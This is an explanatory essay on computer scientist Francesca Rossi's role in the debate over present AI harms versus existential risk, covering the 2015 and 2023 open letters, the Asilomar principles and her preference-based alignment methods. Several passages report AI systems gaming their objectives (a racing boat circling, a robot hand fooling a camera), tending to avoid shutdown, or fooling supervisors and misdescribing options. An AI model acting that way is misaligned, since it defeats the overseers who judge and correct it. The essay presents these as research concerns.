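# Francesca Rossi on present AI harms and existential risk

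## Rossi's career, the dispute over AI priorities and the 2015 open letter

Francesca Rossi is an Italian computer scientist who leads IBM's work on responsible AI and AI governance. She is an IBM Fellow, the company's highest technical rank, and from 2022 to 2024 she was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field. Since 2015 she has taken part, as a signatory, adviser and speaker, in a debate over whether to focus first on the harm AI systems already do or on the catastrophe that far more capable systems might cause.

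Rossi came to that argument from a fairly technical area of AI. Her January 2016 curriculum vitae (Rossi, 2016) lists a 1993 doctorate from Pisa with a thesis on constraints and concurrency, a post at the University of Padova from 1998, a full professorship there from 2001, and a sabbatical as a Radcliffe fellow at Harvard in 2014–15. She joined IBM's Watson research centre in October 2015, at first on leave from Padova. According to her IBM Research staff profile, *Francesca Rossi*, she was a professor at Padova for 20 years, and her interests include constraint reasoning, preferences and collective decision-making.

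A constraint problem consists of variables and restrictions on the values they may take together. In a school timetable, for example, no teacher can have two classes at once. Some constraints are "soft", meaning a solution may break them but incurs a penalty. Researchers who work on preferences study how a program can represent what someone would rather have, and those in computational social choice study how to combine many people's rankings into one decision, as an election does. To someone with this training, a machine's ethics looks like a set of limits on its choices and rankings among them, and Rossi's first work on the subject took that form.

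### What the two sides want

Present harms are those that AI systems already in use cause or can cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, opaque decisions and false information. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Arguments about this risk mostly concern superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Brundage (2015) defines superintelligence similarly in a review of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that such a system could threaten human survival.

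People who prioritize present harms point out that these harms already have victims and that researchers understand the problems well enough to make progress on them. They regard fears about superintelligence as speculation. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) cites the scholar Kate Crawford, who in 2016 called such fears a distraction from AI's real problems, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's objection was as much about usefulness as likelihood, because he saw no way to work productively on overpopulation on a planet where nobody has set foot.

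Those who instead prioritize existential risk argue that an outcome that ended or permanently crippled humanity would be far worse than any harm on record, so even a small chance of it may deserve a large effort. They add that methods for controlling a very capable AI system may take decades to develop and must be ready before the system exists.

These aims are compatible, and a government can pursue both. They seem to conflict because both require limited research money and the time of qualified researchers. News coverage of extinction can also crowd out coverage of a faulty credit-scoring system. The stakes are higher in regulation, since a legislature that writes its rules around hypothetical future systems may leave products already on the market alone, which some critics suspect companies want. But a law that covers only familiar harms may leave nobody responsible for unfamiliar ones.

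### "Near" and "long" as a bundle of questions

People usually describe this dispute as a split between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone, two researchers then at Oxford and Cambridge, argue that these labels combine four separate distinctions, each a matter of degree. The first, capabilities, is whether research deals with current AI systems or much more advanced ones. The second, impacts, is when the effects on society arrive, whatever system produces them. The third, certainty, is how well understood or speculative an issue is. The fourth, extremity, is whether to weigh harms of every size or favour those that might be very large.

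They give inequality as an example of a problem that is both near-term and long-term. Algorithms in use today can perpetuate injustice, and if institutions rely on them increasingly, the resulting inequality could become very long-lasting or even irreversible. The problem is near-term in its capabilities, because the systems already exist, and long-term in its impacts, because the worst damage would come later and persist. A researcher who classifies every problem as one or the other is likely to miss it. The same is true of the way data-hungry applications are slowly changing privacy norms.

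Moral and empirical disagreements underlie the four dimensions. The moral ones include whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people not yet born, and whether the worst-off should come first. The empirical ones include how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can do useful work on systems that do not exist yet. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about current AI and still set different priorities.

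The analysis does not settle the dispute or claim to. Very extreme impacts tend to be uncertain, so anyone with a fixed budget still has to weigh how extreme an impact is against how certain it is. The scheme does make vague statements easier to question. A scientist who wants today's problems to come first may mean today's systems, effects that people feel today, or problems that researchers understand well enough to solve. Only some of these claims conflict with working on existential risk.

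### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Rossi's public involvement with the long-term side began at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce extreme risks from technology, organised it to bring AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Rossi among the eleven members of the scientific organising committee, along with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind.

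The organisers deliberately combined near-term and long-term questions. One session dealt with jobs and the economy, and another with law and liability, including who pays when a self-driving car crashes. Two others dealt with the long-term questions. One covered whether an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and sustained process of machine self-improvement, was science or fiction. The other covered how and when researchers might create human-level AI, and Rossi sat on that panel. FLI kept the press out and promised not to release anyone's remarks without permission, and the slides it posted on the conference page include none by Rossi. Her place on the panel shows that she thought the question fit for scientists to discuss, but not how she answered it.

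The open letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed within days. The signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and would increasingly affect society, and they recommended research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial. Perhaps its most pointed sentence is "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter does not contain the words *extinction*, *existential* or *superintelligence*, or the words *bias*, *discrimination* or *privacy*. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown or any particular regulation. FLI put Rossi fifth on its list of prominent signatories, as professor at Padova and Harvard, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and co-chair of an AAAI committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues.

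The substance of the open letter was in an attached paper, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) listed many topics under two headings, short-term and long-term, and thanked Rossi among some twenty people for feedback.

The first short-term topic is the economy, including which jobs automation will take, in what order, and whether the losses will fall unevenly by race, class and gender. Turning to law and ethics, the drafters remark that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They also ask how such a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and costly damage to property, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and how privacy will be affected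 once AI can interpret camera footage and email. The examples do not include discrimination by algorithms themselves, which would soon become one of the main topics in debates on present harms.

The computer science part has four headings: verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system can still do damage after a flawless proof, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The second failure is one of validity, which the drafters illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will dump and collect the same dirt over and over. Its designers should have specified a clean floor instead. Security covers deliberate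 manipulation by outsiders, and control covers people's ability to intervene once a system is running.

For the long term, Russell and colleagues kept the same four headings and raised the stakes under each:

- Verification gets harder when a system rewrites itself, partly because Gödel's incompleteness results limit how far a formal system can vouch for others like it.
- Under validity comes the difficulty of "aligning" a powerful system's values with human ones. Nobody can write even a body of law into a mathematical goal, so the drafters suggest systems that infer preferences by watching people act.
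- Security may call for "containers" around systems whose behaviour nobody can yet trust.
- A system that pursues a task has reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task once it is off. The drafters want research on designs without this tendency, which they call corrigible.

They also list the intelligence explosion as a subject for study, but quote a 2008–09 AAAI panel that reported "overall skepticism" about the prospect.

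They argue that a non-negligible probability of machines surpassing people at most cognitive tasks justifies a modest investment in the long-term list, as the chance of a fire justifies home insurance. Few experts would rule out such machines with great confidence, and confident scientific dismissals have a poor record. In 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine". But an insurance policy pays out after a fire, whereas early research on machines that nobody has built may turn out to be useless, which was Ng's complaint. Even if the argument succeeds completely, it supports some spending on long-term risk but doesn't establish whether that spending should come before work on bias or privacy.

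### What the signature is worth

Rossi's signature on the letter shows little about her priorities, because the signatories asked for both short-term and long-term research without ranking either above the other. Sharply opposed researchers signed it, including Bostrom and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, so her signature does not show which of them she was closer to. In 2016 Etzioni published an article that used a survey of researchers to argue that superintelligent AI was no threat to humanity. Russell, another signatory, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not addressed the reason for the influence of Bostrom's book, and that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being close.

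Rossi's signature on the open letter implies that she did not think research on making AI safe was premature in 2015. She also helped to plan the conference and commented on the research agenda, so she presumably knew that the long-term half existed and did not think it disreputable. Galef (2015) announced in *January 2015 Newsletter* that Rossi had joined FLI's scientific advisory board. This is a closer tie than a signature, though an adviser to an organisation need not share its order of priorities.

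Rossi also signed a second letter (hosted by Stop Killer Robots, 2015), which AI and robotics researchers issued at the IJCAI conference in July 2015. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Signing this one committed her to a position, because a reasonable colleague could have rejected such a specific ban.

### The grant

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million in January 2015, saying he was moved by seeing leading researchers call AI safety important. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants that summer and planned to give them about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a later total of $6.5 million. Bostrom's strategic research centre was to receive $1.5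 million. Other winners proposed to make AI explain its decisions or to keep its economic effects beneficial, so in this case worry about the far future also brought new money to nearer problems.

In one of the funded projects, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed to model the trade-off between safety research aimed at different time horizons. He reasoned that more people will work on long-term problems later, while near-term work has to be done now or not at all, and that people are better at solving problems that are close in time. Someone whose main concern is superintelligence can accept these reasons for near-term work.

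Rossi was among the winners, with a recommended amount of $275,000 for her project "Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems" (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*). She welcomed the programme for its emphasis on safe AI and on work across disciplines, and thought it filled a gap in international funding.

The project applied Rossi's earlier methods to a new subject. She expected that people and machines would increasingly have to make decisions together in driving, assistive technology and health care. She planned to write basic ethical "laws" as constraints on what a machine may do, and to add further constraints whose priorities could vary by context. A conflict-resolution engine would settle clashes between them. Because a machine acting under uncertainty cannot always be sure of obeying the laws, the design would cap the risk of breaking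 them. Finally, ordinary preference aggregation combines everyone's rankings as given, but Rossi's team wanted a procedure that also checks the result against safety limits and ethical principles, to prevent a group from choosing a dangerous option by vote.

This work falls towards the near end of Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, though it is not strictly about present harms. Rossi expected the machines soon, and the failures she had in mind were reckless or unethical decisions, far less severe than human extinction. Her choice of topic is better evidence than her signature because it shows how she spent her own time. But it shows what an expert on constraints and preferences could contribute, which may not be what she thought the whole field should do first.

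Rossi wrote and spoke about the same subject for very different audiences. In November 2015, *From the WP* (Conn, 2015) pointed readers to an article she had written for the *Washington Post* on how to teach a machine to be moral, and to her work with philosophers and psychologists to make AI both trustworthy and trusted. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, by Greene, Rossi and colleagues, presented the programme to AI researchers at the 2016 AAAI conference and won a prize there for innovative ideas. That summer Rossi joined a colloquium at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose researchers work mainly on the dangers of superintelligence. Her slides on the project (Rossi, 2017) list her talk there as "Moral Preferences", a title she also used elsewhere that year.

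## Asilomar 2017 and value alignment as a problem of today

FLI held a second AI conference, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar in California in January 2017. According to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), a workshop for the institute's grant winners began on 3 January and the main conference ended on 8 January. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants. Rossi again helped plan the event as one of seven members of the scientific organising committee.

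People from both sides of the dispute over priorities attended. Bostrom and Musk sat on a panel about what might follow human-level AI. Crawford, who had called fears of superintelligence a distraction, joined a panel on law, and Ng joined one on automation and work. Rossi presented her FLI project in a session on value learning, the study of how machines can learn what people care about, and later sat on the ethics panel. She had been on the human-level AI panel in Puerto Rico, but at Asilomar she was on no panel about human-level AI or superintelligence.

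### How FLI chose the 23 principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected views from published reports on AI, condensed them into a list, and revised it after surveying the people due to attend. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added some principles and wrote competing versions of others. The institute then polled all the attendees on every version. At least 90% of them supported each of the 23 principles on the final list. Such a high threshold favours statements that people can accept for different reasons, and the attendees did not have to say which principles mattered most.

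A legislative resolution on LegiScan, a website that tracks bills, reproduces the full list of Asilomar principles. It has three parts: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The second part contains most of the present concerns, although the words *bias* and *discrimination* do not appear in the list. Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Under principle 8, any autonomous system involved in a court's decisions should give an explanation that a competent person can audit. Under principle 12, people should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate.

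The third part deals with much more capable systems. Developers would keep strict control of AI that can improve or copy itself under principle 22, and would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity under principle 23. Principle 21 mentions existential risks, which the 2015 letter did not, and calls for planning "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is roughly the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a researcher who thought the probability was close to zero could sign and still want to spend very little on existential risks.

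Under Principle 19, "capability caution", researchers should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI because they have reached no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, agreed with this one but told FLI that it bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he considered that concern a distraction from nearer problems such as job loss. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who also signed, welcomed it because he thought AI safety researchers should assume the worst case, as cryptographers do.

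### Rossi's interview of 26 January

Rossi explained her signature in *Francesca Rossi Interview* (Conn, 2017), which FLI published later that month. She said that the principles had existed before but nobody had written them down, and that she was impressed by how much people from different disciplines agreed. She thought it important to sign "at least the principles that basically everybody unanimously agreed on", to help guide the research community. We learn more from this explanation than from her 2015 signature alone, but her reason was the consensus, and she did not mention the principle on existential risk.

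Asked which principles interested her most, Rossi discussed shared prosperity, capability caution, personal privacy and value alignment. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values. Principle 10 requires it of "highly autonomous" systems. Rossi called this principle the one closest to her heart, but she wanted to extend it to systems that work closely with people, including those where a person makes the final decision, because she considered alignment just as essential there. She argued that a human and a machine can only be a real team if the human is sure that the machine works with compatible values. People would have to write down the values that matter for each job and task, and researchers would then have to find ways to build them in.

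This extension matters because giving a human the last word may not be a sufficient safeguard. A doctor can reject a bad recommendation, but the software chooses which treatments to show and in what order, so its priorities still influence the doctor's decision.

Conn then mentioned a conversation with Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales. Walsh had objected that people treat alignment as something to worry about when machines approach superintelligence, although it is already a problem. Rossi agreed completely and said alignment needed solving "not because we think that there will be some sort of superintelligence", but because of the systems that already worked with doctors and other professionals.

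Rossi gave a reason for urgency that does not depend on superintelligence, but she did not say that superintelligence was impossible or harmless. The contrast with superintelligence came from the question. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, she took a position on capabilities, since she wanted work on the AI systems of the time, and left the other three dimensions open.

Her comment on capability caution is more distinctive, because Weld and Yampolskiy had both taken that principle to be about danger, whereas Rossi talked about benefits. She favoured AI that augments human intelligence rather than replacing it, and in that respect she saw no upper limit to what AI could do. She did not dismiss the idea of extremely capable systems, but she imagined them as partners to people who would still make the decisions. She did not discuss what happens if such a system becomes too capable for its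 human partner to judge its advice.

Rossi also included long-term questions in the field. In her workshop slides, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* (Rossi, 2017), she invited papers for a new journal track on AI and society covering both short-term and long-term effects.

### Alignment as a distance between rankings

The same slides list "Morality as a distance between preference orderings" among the project's future directions. Rossi had introduced the idea in 2016 in *Moral Preferences*, which drew on the economist Amartya Sen's view that morality requires people to judge the preferences themselves. Ordinary decision theory requires only that preferences be consistent, but a butler robot with perfectly consistent preferences might still cook the cat when the fridge is empty.

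With Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei and Brent Venable, Rossi turned this into a procedure. They express both the user's preferences and the ethical priorities as CP-nets, or conditional preference networks. A CP-net is a set of rules such as "if the meal includes meat, prefer red wine to white, other things being equal". A program can use a few such rules to rank whole meals, though it may leave some pairs unranked.

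*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) defines the distance between two orderings by comparing them on every pair of options. A pair adds 0 if both orderings rank it the same way or both leave it unranked, and 1 if they rank it in opposite ways. If only one ordering ranks the pair, it adds a penalty of at least 0.5 but less than 1. The distance is the total divided by the number of pairs that at least one ordering ranks, and it runs from 0 for identical orderings to 1 for exact opposites.

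Suppose a hospital uses software to choose between four therapies. The manager ranks them by cost, cheapest first:

A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D

The ethical order ranks them by how much they help the patient:

C ≻ B ≻ D ≻ A

Four options make six pairs. The two orders differ on A and B, A and C, A and D, and B and C. Both put B and C before D. The distance is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67.

Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, explain how the system uses this number. If the distance is below a threshold, the system follows the user's preferences, and the manager gets therapy A. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, the manager's preferences are too far from the ethical order, so the system goes down the manager's list until it finds an acceptable compromise. A second threshold limits how far a single decision may be from the ethical priorities. In this simplified example, it allows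 one place below the top of the ethical order. The system therefore rejects therapy A, which is at the bottom of that order, and recommends therapy B, which is second. Therapy B is neither the cheapest therapy nor the best for the patient.

In *Preferences and ethical principles in decision making* (2018), the same four researchers reported an experiment in which following the ethical priorities did not significantly worsen decisions from the user's point of view. An exact comparison soon becomes impractical as features are added, because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of options, and 20 features give more than a million. Loreggia and colleagues devised two faster approximations, whose average error was at most 10% in their tests.

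The harder problem is that someone has to supply the ethical order and both thresholds. If the hospital sets the first threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the software recommends therapy A, the worst one for the patient. The measure also treats all disagreements as equally serious. If a user ranks ten options and agrees with the ethical order about nine of them but puts the ethically worst one first, only 9 of the 45 pairs are reversed. That is a distance of 0.2, so the user passes the check and gets the worst option. This is a serious gap for anyone concerned with rare catastrophes. The hard constraints in Rossi's earlier work with Greene could close it, but only if somebody had foreseen the bad option and written a rule against it.

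A second method uses examples instead of rules. Parents might show a film recommender which films their children may and may not watch. The system learns one policy from these examples and another from viewers' ratings, and its designer sets how much weight each policy gets. In *Building ethically aligned AI*, Rossi (2019) presented both methods to general readers as ways to set boundaries for a specific application.

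### Does this work prepare for stronger systems?

In *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017), Walsh proposed deleting "highly" from principle 10, because even a barely autonomous system should be aligned. He added that enforcing the principle now would help with the harder problem of aligning more sophisticated systems. If he is right, much of the conflict between those focused on present harms and those focused on existential risk disappears, since the same research serves both.

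Walsh did not explain the reasoning, but Rossi's own work suggests what it might be. Under the name "specification gaming", Rossi and Mattei list more failures like the robot vacuum cleaner example in the 2015 research agenda. In a boat-racing game, one program circled through the same reward targets instead of racing. A sorting program always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted under the measure used to evaluate it. Such failures do little harm today and can even be funny, but a far more capable system could fail in the same way with much worse results. It therefore makes sense to learn which remedies work while the mistakes are still minor.

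One objection is that Rossi's approach works only if people can state the relevant values in advance and someone can check what the system does, and these conditions may not last.

The second condition is the more worrying one for people who fear superintelligence. Rossi and Mattei's list also includes a robot hand that moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp the object, and anyone judging by the picture would have approved. They also praise the Go program AlphaGo's surprising move against the champion Lee Sedol as an example of useful machine creativity. But a reviewer who would never have thought of a move may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or harmful. A doctor in this position who overrules the machine will often be wrong, and one who approves everything provides no real check. The distance measure does not help, because it compares descriptions of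 the options, and a system that misdescribes a therapy will get the wrong one approved. Good results with weaker systems are also limited evidence, since a system may behave well under supervision only because it cannot yet fool its supervisors.

Stated values can cause problems even without deception, and some of the evidence comes from Rossi's own work. Greene, Rossi and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a rule like "don't kill" is useless to a machine that cannot tell which of its movements would kill someone. They thought that fully implementing any of the main ethical theories seemed to require something like general intelligence. More capable systems should be better at understanding what a rule means, but they might still not obey it.

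*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), another paper Rossi co-authored, examines the rule against cutting in line, using answers from 301 people about queues at a deli, an airport and a bathroom. Its examples show that people see many exceptions to the rule. A customer who has dropped a spoon can probably go to the front for a new one, while a customer who wants a soda probably cannot, even if the delay is the same. Fixed rules fail in cases their writers did not foresee, and systems trained on examples fail when an exception is unlike anything in the training data. Both weaknesses matter more as systems enter unfamiliar situations.

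Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) go further in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They argue that nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model, so its alignment can never be complete. This is a direct problem for Rossi's 2017 proposal to write down values for every task. Their examples of harm include toxic speech and AI agents that take unauthorised actions, so the problem applies to present harms as well as future ones.

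Others doubt that value alignment should be based on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the common practice of defining human values as preferences, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions whether a machine that matches people's preferences thereby matches their values. This criticism applies only partly to Rossi, because she keeps the ethical ordering separate from the user's preferences and lets it override them, but she still represents ethics as a ranking of options. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, add that preferences change through contact with technology, so an AI system may help shape the preferences it is supposed to follow.

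These recent criticisms are mostly conceptual and concern the difficulty of stating values more than the danger that overseers will be misled. They do not refute Walsh, who said only that present work would help. It probably does, by showing how systems fail and which cases rules do not cover. But the objection is strong enough that someone worried about superintelligence could support all of Rossi's research and still want separate work on systems that people cannot reliably check. In 2018 Rossi and Mattei were still asking who should decide the ethical boundary, and in testimony in 2023 Rossi called alignment an open problem.

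### From the machine to the company

By the early 2020s, Rossi's work at IBM had shifted much of her attention from algorithms to organisations. In the Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), she said that IBM had begun with high-level principles, but that developers could not tell from them what to do in their daily work. She co-chaired IBM's AI Ethics Board with the company's chief privacy officer. Staff had to refer to the board any AI product that might raise ethical problems. The board could approve the sale, write restrictions on use into the contract, or refuse the sale because of the technology, the purpose or the client.

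In *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, a profile for *Fortune*, Baram (2021) quotes Rossi as saying, "Technology is not ethical or unethical, it's the whole ecosystem around it". The profile names privacy, fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency as the pillars of IBM's approach. It does not mention superintelligence or extinction, though an article about a company's ethics programme gave her little reason to raise them. In 2017 she had talked about building values into a machine, but by 2021 she talked at least as much about training staff, testing for bias and deciding what to sell, all of which are aimed at present harms.

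Rossi still worked on the technical question of how to embed human values in AI. She told the Carnegie Council that neither data nor rules alone would be enough, because rules are brittle and incomplete while data can miss a rule that is obvious to people. Her largest research project at IBM tried to combine the two, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, careful thinking. *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (Rossi and Loreggia, 2019) considers an early version, in which a fast, learned component would handle preferences while a slow, logical one checked its ethics.

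Rossi described this as long-term work, meaning it would not lead to an IBM product for years. One aim was a machine that uses knowledge of how people make decisions to warn them when they are relying on intuition and should think more carefully. Such a machine could improve a doctor's decisions. But it would need to judge the doctor's reasoning more reliably than the doctor can, so it would be harder to rely on the doctor to notice the machine's mistakes.

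## Rossi's statements in the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the dispute over AI priorities to the general public. In spring 2023, two appeals from researchers and executives, the pause letter and the extinction statement, dominated the dispute. Rossi, by then president of AAAI, opposed the pause letter in print. She did not discuss extinction in her article, interview or parliamentary testimony that year.

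The first appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories raised both near and distant worries, including mach
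-generated propaganda, the automation of all jobs, and the risk of losing control of civilization. They also wanted new regulators, liability for harm, and government tracking of very large computing facilities.

The second appeal, the extinction statement, is a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced it on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no law, pause or research programme, and they did not rank extinction above present harms. The Center added in its release that the world must deal with the damage AI already does. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories at launch.

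Rossi is not in the Future of Life Institute's selection of prominent pause-letter signatories from 5 May 2023, when the letter had 27,565 signatures. The selection does include Bart Selman, her predecessor as AAAI president, and Grady Booch, another IBM Fellow. She is also not among the first fifty names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which include Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, also a former AAAI president. Both selections are partial, so she could still have signed either document. Even a confirmed absence would be weak evidence of her views, since people also leave letters unsigned because nobody asked them, they dislike a phrase or they have an employer to consider, but Rossi did state her view on the pause.

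### Her case against a pause

On 24 May 2023 the World Economic Forum published *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security*, an article by Rossi and her IBM colleague Christina Montgomery. Montgomery and Rossi (2023) granted that the pause letter's signatories meant well, but thought the signatories had missed a basic point, that "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions". In their view, companies could make AI better by building ethics into its design and training, without stopping training. They also noted that some companies seemed to be investing less in AI ethics, and predicted that a pause on top of this would only cause more harm.

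The article contains Rossi's most direct statement that year on present and future risks. She and Montgomery wrote that it would be wrong to consider only the risks of future systems and neglect those of current ones. This is a weaker claim than saying that present harms should come first. They wanted work on ethics and value alignment to start now and to change as AI changes.

One weakness in Montgomery and Rossi's case against the pause is that they twice called it a "blanket pause", although the signatories had asked for much less. Almost two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the proposal did not cover all AI research or systems already on the market. The signatories also wanted developers to redirect their research towards making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, which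 is close to what Montgomery and Rossi wanted.

The other weakness is the word "control". A company can decide whether to train a model, sell it or switch it off, and in this sense the systems were under control. The pause letter's signatories must have assumed this, since they asked for a pause. But they denied that anyone, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" what the systems do. Montgomery and Rossi partly conceded this when they listed "a profound lack of transparency into how these systems operate" among the risks.

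Rossi made the argument more carefully in an interview for Radio Davos, a World Economic Forum podcast, recorded before the European Parliament voted on the EU's AI Act. Asked whether AI was developing too fast, she separated research and development from deployment and use. She wanted research and development to go even faster, because they help people understand how to reduce the problems. She thought caution and regulation belonged mainly in deployment and use.

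This makes sense if the harm comes from using a system, as it does when a biased program screens job applicants. People who fear a loss of control think training itself may be dangerous, because developers may not learn what a larger model can do until it exists. They can welcome faster safety research and still want slower training of the largest models, but Rossi's division puts both in the same stage.

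Others also opposed the pause letter out of concern for AI's present harms. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* replied that AI's harms are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. The researchers, who had published a well-known critique of large language models in 2021, wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they also accused the letter's signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype". *Measuring the Machine*, a 2026 review, reports that virtually all critics of the two appeals thought the appeals neglected AI's current problems. Rossi shared part of that concern, but she praised the signatories' intentions and did not call their fears a distraction.

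Her ties to the other side may help explain the milder tone. London Futurists' page for *ChatGPT raises old and new concerns*, a podcast she recorded in 2023, lists her as a member of FLI's scientific advisory board, so the tie she formed in 2015 had lasted. The conversation covered whether the methods for making existing AI responsible are also the best ones for aligning artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Chace, one of the hosts, reports that Rossi hoped progress on the first problem would teach valuable lessons about the second, and even about aligning superintelligence. Toby Walsh had expressed much the same hope in 2017. Chace also reports that she doubted more data and computing power alone would close the gap between machines and people. He reports no remark from her on the pause or on extinction.

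### The AAAI presidents' letter

Rossi is listed first among the nineteen past, serving and incoming presidents of AAAI who signed another letter in spring 2023. The letter is undated. Pyle, in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, puts it in March, the month of the pause letter, but there is no firmer evidence of the exact date.

The presidents offered what they called "a balanced perspective". They began with benefits such as cancer screening, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein structures. The concerns they listed were errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for "bad actors" and effects on jobs. They mentioned neither a pause nor extinction. They asked governments to fund research on large models, encourage good risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications" and fight criminal uses of AI. They wanted companies to give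 university researchers access to their models and to share what they were doing about safety and fairness. They encouraged AAAI to expand its work on the short-term and longer-term effects of AI.

The presidents' letter is hard to read as a rebuttal of the pause letter, given what else its signatories signed. Selman also signed the pause letter, and Horvitz also signed the extinction statement, so evidently neither saw a contradiction. The presidents' letter shows which concerns nineteen people could agree to name, but it doesn't show what each thought about the concerns they left out.

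The group's vocabulary had also changed more than its membership. Seven of the nineteen were on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories in 2015: Rossi, Selman, Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich in four of the first five places, and Tom Mitchell, Henry Kautz and Alan Mackworth further down. The 2015 letter named no particular harms. By 2023 they named bias and privacy, because AI products had made both familiar, and still mentioned "longer-term effects" as a topic for conferences and workshops.

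### Testimony to the Italian parliament

On 3 October 2023 Rossi gave written evidence to an inquiry into AI by Italy's Chamber of Deputies. *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("How to support a responsible approach to artificial intelligence"; Rossi, 2023) contains her fullest account of risk from that year.

She grouped the risks by the technology that introduced them. She said machine learning had brought problems of privacy, discrimination, opacity and vulnerability to attack. Generative AI made these worse and added dangerous content, plausible falsehoods and leaks of confidential or copyrighted material. It could also have a greater effect on work, education, creative activity and democracy, and malicious or ill-informed users might cause "undesired and dangerous" behaviour. She did not list superintelligence or loss of control, though she may have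 thought them out of place before a parliament asking how to govern AI in Italy.

Her main recommendation was use-based regulation, which assigns risk and duties to applications of AI instead of the underlying technology. Riskier applications would face closer scrutiny, and each participant's duties would depend on its role. The roles she named included collecting data, analysing it, training and testing a foundation model, building a more specific model on top of it, supplying the finished product, and using that product. A foundation model is a general model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks.

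Bias was her main example. She argued that people can adequately detect and reduce it only in the more specific models whose purpose and setting are known, not in the foundation model. For instance, a company that screens job applicants has to check whether men and women with the same qualifications are equally likely to be shortlisted, while a hospital has to check whether a skin-cancer program works equally well on dark and light skin, and no single test of the foundation model would cover both.

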